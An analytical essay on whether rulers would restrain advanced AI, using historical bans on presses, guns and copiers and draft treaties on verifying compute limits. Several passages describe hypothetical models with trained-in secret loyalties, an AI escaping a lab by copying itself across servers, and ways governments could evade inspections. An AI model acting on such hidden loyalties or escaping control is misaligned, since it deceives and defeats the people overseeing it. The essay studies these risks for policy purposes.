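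Many rulers may believe that AI is dangerous only if someone careless builds it. Suppose each of two rival rulers puts the risk at 5 per cent if he builds it and 50 per cent if his rival does. If his rival holds back, building is worth about 143 to him and holding back is worth 100. If his rival builds, building is worth about 48 and holding back is worth 25. Both rulers therefore build, even though both are afraid and would much prefer that neither did.

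AI companies make a similar argument. Hinton told Kennedy that Anthropic was right to warn about the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument that it should keep developing AI because China might otherwise get there first. Anthropic may be more careful than its competitors, but each company can believe that about itself, and they can't all be right.

Restraint would be easier if a ruler believed instead, as Harari's palace story suggests, that AI will overthrow only the government that relies on it. In the game, a ruler who held back would then be safe from takeover, though he would still be weaker if his rival successfully built AI. He would hold back whenever he put the risk above one third, whatever his rival did, so he would not need a treaty. But an AI that captured a rival government would also control its army, so he might not be safe for long.

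An accident abroad may do little to persuade rulers to restrain AI if they blame it on carelessness. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, American officials might decide that the Chinese were reckless and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. An accident in one of the best American laboratories would be harder for them to dismiss.

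## Where the comparison with presses, guns and copiers fails

Unlike most rulers who restricted presses, guns and copiers, a government that fears AI has to worry about accidents abroad. Its position differs from theirs in several other ways. Most of these differences make restraint less likely, but some give rulers a better reason to cooperate than the sultans or shoguns had.

### AI can replace the people a ruler depends on

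Governments used presses and copiers too, but the machines made a bigger difference to subjects, who had no other quick way to reach thousands of readers. AI could make a bigger difference to the ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, KGB special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

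If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group could take or keep power without them. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve everyone but obeys one person when it matters. A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup or design weapons. The plotters might be politicians, generals or the heads of an AI company.

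The comparison fails if AI makes rulers more secure. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler blocks a technology only if adopting it would make him less secure. An AI that replaces unreliable soldiers would make him more secure, as police use of facial recognition seems to have done in China, so wanting to keep power would give him a reason to develop it faster.

But a ruler benefits only if the AI obeys him. Secret loyalties make Harari's warning to dictators more serious, because a ruler may be unable to tell whether the AI guarding his palace obeys the company that trained it. If he has also dismissed his human guards, nobody is left to stop an AI that tries to take power for itself.

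But he can guard against this without slowing AI development, by putting his own people in charge of the laboratory or having experts check its models for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues also recommend these checks, along with rules against AI systems helping with coups and access to the most capable models shared among several institutions. A ruler who hopes to use AI to escape such limits will not want the rules or the shared access.

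### A state monopoly need not slow AI down

Rulers who restricted guns and copiers kept using them. The shogun's guards carried matchlocks, and the KGB had photocopiers. A government that followed their example would take over its AI laboratories, or license a few of them, and keep the best models for itself. This would protect it from domestic opponents without making AI any less capable. It might speed up development, since the state could pool chips and researchers that companies now compete for. In 1946 the US Congress gave the government a monopoly on the materials for nuclear weapons, and the country's stockpile grew from about nine bombs that year to about 300 four years later.

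A monopoly could still make AI development easier to stop later. Maas found that countries held back more readily when one institution owned the project. A government with a single laboratory could close it with one order, and the laboratory would have no domestic competitors. But the government would still be competing with foreign governments, and the laboratory would employ many officials whose careers depended on the project.

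Some proposals would restrain governments as well as companies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty whose parties would promise not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. This is a ban in the strict sense, which rulers have rarely accepted. Abdülhamid II removed even his own government's telephones, but he could still send orders by telegraph.

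Under the most detailed draft treaty, rulers would have something to fall back on too. They could keep using the existing AI systems that help them watch and govern people, and would give up only those that might replace the rulers themselves. This could make a strict ban easier for a ruler to accept than the historical record suggests, but it also raises a moral objection to such a ban.

### A ruler cannot make himself safe at home

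Exiles could smuggle pamphlets into the Ottoman Empire, but a printing press in Paris could not overthrow the sultan by itself. An AI that escaped from a laboratory in California might be able to overthrow a government in Asia, so a ruler who stops his own laboratories removes only part of the danger.

A partial halt would gain little time, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries paused together but let everyone else continue, another country would probably catch up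 in a couple of years.

An escaped AI would also be much harder to destroy than a machine. Janissaries could wreck the Greek press in Istanbul in an afternoon, but a model that could copy itself to new servers might be running in many countries before anyone noticed. *The Closing Window* cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, of extreme countermeasures such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses set off high in the atmosphere. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

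A defender of the argument can count this difference as an advantage. The shoguns could ignore French guns as long as the French stayed away. A ruler who thinks any laboratory could produce an AI that overthrows him has a reason to want limits everywhere. Rulers who suppressed presses and guns usually had no such reason. Scher and colleagues rely on this motive. They expect the United States and China, once convinced of the danger, to offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and to sanction those that refuse.

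They would also let members disrupt a project that ignored these measures. *The Closing Window* accepts that this might take military force in extreme cases, and argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own laboratories would probably be worried enough to use it. They may be, but an attack based on faulty intelligence, or on a country with nuclear weapons, could start the kind of war that rulers also fear. The defence also assumes that rulers believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

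### The leading states are rivals

The shoguns could let their guns fall behind because nobody attacked Japan for two centuries. The two leading AI powers are each other's main military and economic rivals, and a lead in AI can disappear within months. When rulers in the historical cases faced strong foreign powers, they relaxed their restrictions. The shogunate let the lords buy modern weapons after Perry's visit, and Abdülhamid let in some typewriters after the American and British embassies protested.

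Arms control is a more encouraging precedent. *The Closing Window* points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an AI agreement would not need trust either, but would need agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each government has enough confidence that the other is also holding back.

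The first START treaty took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, and Christiano thinks AI could take over within three years. Missiles in silos earn no money, so the United States and the Soviet Union could scrap some at little economic cost. A halt on larger models would cost AI companies future income that investors have already paid for, even if existing models stayed in use. A war between the United States and China would end negotiations and probably make both governments want more powerful AI immediately.

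The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that AI safety lacks time more than anything else, because economic and geopolitical pressures keep pushing development forward. Neither of the two governments can gain much time alone, but the Center argues that they could do so together.

### What inspectors could find

Tokugawa officials could not find every gun, because a farmer could hide one in his roof and a village smith could make another. The chips used to train large AI models are easier to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that consists of a handful of companies. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Nobody could secretly build a competing factory today.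 Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, and governments could halt production if they lost track.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depends on this. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and a council led by the United States and China would run the agreement.

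The hardest task is finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements and found that most focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s because it needs far more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size, but smaller sites look ordinary. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four that used less.

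How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. It compares the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations with 10²⁷, the limit in two of the other proposals:

| H100s | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
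| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 16 | Two server boxes | 5 years | 5,000 years |

Satellites could probably find the site needed to break the looser limit, but someone could break the MIRI limit in a month using a site that looks like a supermarket. The looser limit is therefore easier to verify, but it allows models a thousand times larger, which may be too dangerous.

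Better training methods make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years the 16 chips that anyone may keep would need about a week to do what now takes them five years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on such methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

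*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that inspectors could stop companies from using forbidden new methods on monitored chips, which would include those in all the largest data centres. Inspectors could not stop someone from inventing a method in a small secret data centre and using it there.

Many chips are already hard to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Its search covered only large sites, so a government could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if somebody tried to hide it.

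Their analysis also leaves out how two rival governments would check each other's compliance. The Soviet police only had to show their own government that every duplicator had a permit, whereas the American government might know where every American chip is and still be unable to prove it to China without opening its military data centres to inspection.

### How ready the checks are

Parties to an AI treaty would have to convince a rival that they were complying, and some available verification methods are much closer to making that possible than others.

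*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as feasible with present technology, but they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. The strictest auditing scheme in the paper adds destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, which its designers call "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

A less intrusive check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. If the response arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method highly but classes it as novel, whereas on-site inspection is established but invasive. Both methods only detect violations, so someone else has to enforce the rules.

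Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Companies do not want rivals to see how their models work, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier cryptographic proofs about AI models did not keep the model's design private. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified centre to process the results confidentially. It estimates that governments could have this working within a few years if they made a serious effort. It rates the prospects for verifying AI in weapons as much worse, since no army wants a rival to inspect its weapons.

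American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses checks that rely on human oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself, and concludes that they all need more research and testing. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Estimates of how well such measures work will remain guesses until someone has tested them against a government that is trying to cheat.

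None of these methods solves the problem of copied models. *The Closing Window* puts the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but one small cluster can run it. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that they have all been deleted. Governments can guard data centres much as Soviet officials locked up copiers, but a finished model can be copied and passed around like a samizdat text.

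Imperfect verification can still be useful, because in the two-ruler game a badly frightened ruler would hold back even if he doubted that his rival would. A less frightened ruler would need more confidence in his rival's restraint, and present methods may not provide it, especially for small sites.

### Acting before anyone has seen the harm

Francis I of France banned printing after Protestants put up placards, and the German princes tightened censorship after a murder. The Tokugawa gun rules followed more than a century of civil war. These rulers knew what they feared because it had already happened, but with AI, a ruler may have to act before anything comparable has happened.

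Tests are supposed to provide the warning, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, AI is improving faster than people's ability to test it. A government could also cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Existing chips may not be secure enough to rule out such cheating by a determined, well-funded state.

Waiting also makes restraint more intrusive. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors need to watch the large sites that could train one. Once it exists, they have to watch every small cluster that could run it and check what people are doing with the model.

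Some rulers did act early. Francis I of Austria refused a railway before railways had spread any revolution, and Fridkin's institute destroyed his copier before samizdat was common. But the institute lost little by breaking up one copier, and the Austrian ban on steam railways ended soon after the emperor died. Wagman's shared warning signs might help, because leaders could agree on what would make them stop before they had a particular model to lose. They would still need a way to measure those signs.

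### Companies and voters also decide

A sultan or a Politburo could restrict a machine without asking the people who made it. Private companies build most advanced AI, and *The Closing Window* predicts that they will resist restraint, because the people who run them tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain a lot from it. The paper cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

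The companies are not uniformly opposed. Leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Asking for the tools is easier than agreeing to slow down, but those companies will now find it harder to argue that verification is pointless.

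Elected leaders have to leave office anyway, but a president might slow AI to win an election. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. Winning votes would be a political motive, but not the one that made rulers restrict presses and guns. Voters who worry about jobs or electricity might also be satisfied with measures that don't restrict the largest models.

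Term limits could also have the opposite effect. Davidson and colleagues warn that an elected leader could use AI to remove the checks on his power. If so, a president who does not want to leave office would have more reason to build it.

Even a powerful central government cannot always make local officials obey. In the 2010s, officials in parts of northern China under-reported pollution and disabled air monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials who depend on a local AI company for growth and prestige might protect it in similar ways, even if Xi sincerely wanted a treaty to work.

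### Would restraint protect oppressive governments?

If rulers limit AI because they want to stay in power, the limits may help them do so. A dictator would probably ask for rules against AI that helps his opponents organise, as the German princes and the parties to the 1936 broadcasting treaty asked for rules against incitement. Democracies that wanted him to sign an agreement might accept this. The limits would also give him a legitimate reason to track researchers and inspect computers, and he could use what he learned against dissidents.

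Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including its centralised computing and its tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Those safeguards would probably work better in countries that already have independent courts.

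A government can limit what AI is able to do without limiting what it may say. A cap on the computation used to train a model applies equally whether the model praises the Communist Party or criticises it. China's registration rule, by contrast, depends on whether a service can influence or mobilise the public. A treaty could include a computation cap without a rule like China's, and inspectors could check how much computation was used without reading anyone's conversations.

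This separation is easier to maintain if governments act early. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to look at how people use AI, and equipment that detects work on biological weapons could also detect work on a banned newspaper. The research restrictions are a problem from the start because they forbid scientists to pursue and share certain ideas. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the rules to be as narrow as possible.

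Even a carefully designed treaty would leave existing surveillance systems in place and remove one thing that might have overthrown the governments that use them. Few of those governments' victims would be better off if an AI took power from everyone, so if the danger is real, this is a weak reason to oppose limits. But people who support a treaty despite this moral objection need good grounds for thinking that it would work and that governments need it now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that made the best-known case for a halt, argues both points far less fully than it argues that superintelligence is dangerous.

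| | Ottoman presses under Abdülhamid II | Tokugawa guns | Soviet copiers | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could gain power | Mainly critics of the sultan | Farmers and rival lords, but also the shogun | Mainly readers of samizdat | Rulers too, if the AI obeys them |
| Who faced limits | Private printers | Farmers, lords and gunsmiths | Individuals and, through permits, institutions | Under a monopoly, everyone but the state; under a strict treaty, the state as well |
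| Where the danger began | Mostly at home, partly among exiles | At home | Mostly at home | In any country with a capable laboratory |
| Foreign rivals | Strong, and able to press for exemptions | Almost none until 1853 | Strong, but copiers mattered little to the contest | Strong, and competing in AI itself |
| Detection | Licences, inspections and samples of type | Registers that missed many guns | Permits and locked rooms, which staff evaded | Good for large data centres, poor for small ones and copied models |
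| Timing | After rulers had seen what presses could do | After a long civil war | Partly in advance | Possibly before any clear warning |
| Who decided | The sultan | The shogunate, with lords and villages enforcing | Party and police | Companies and governments, some of them elected |
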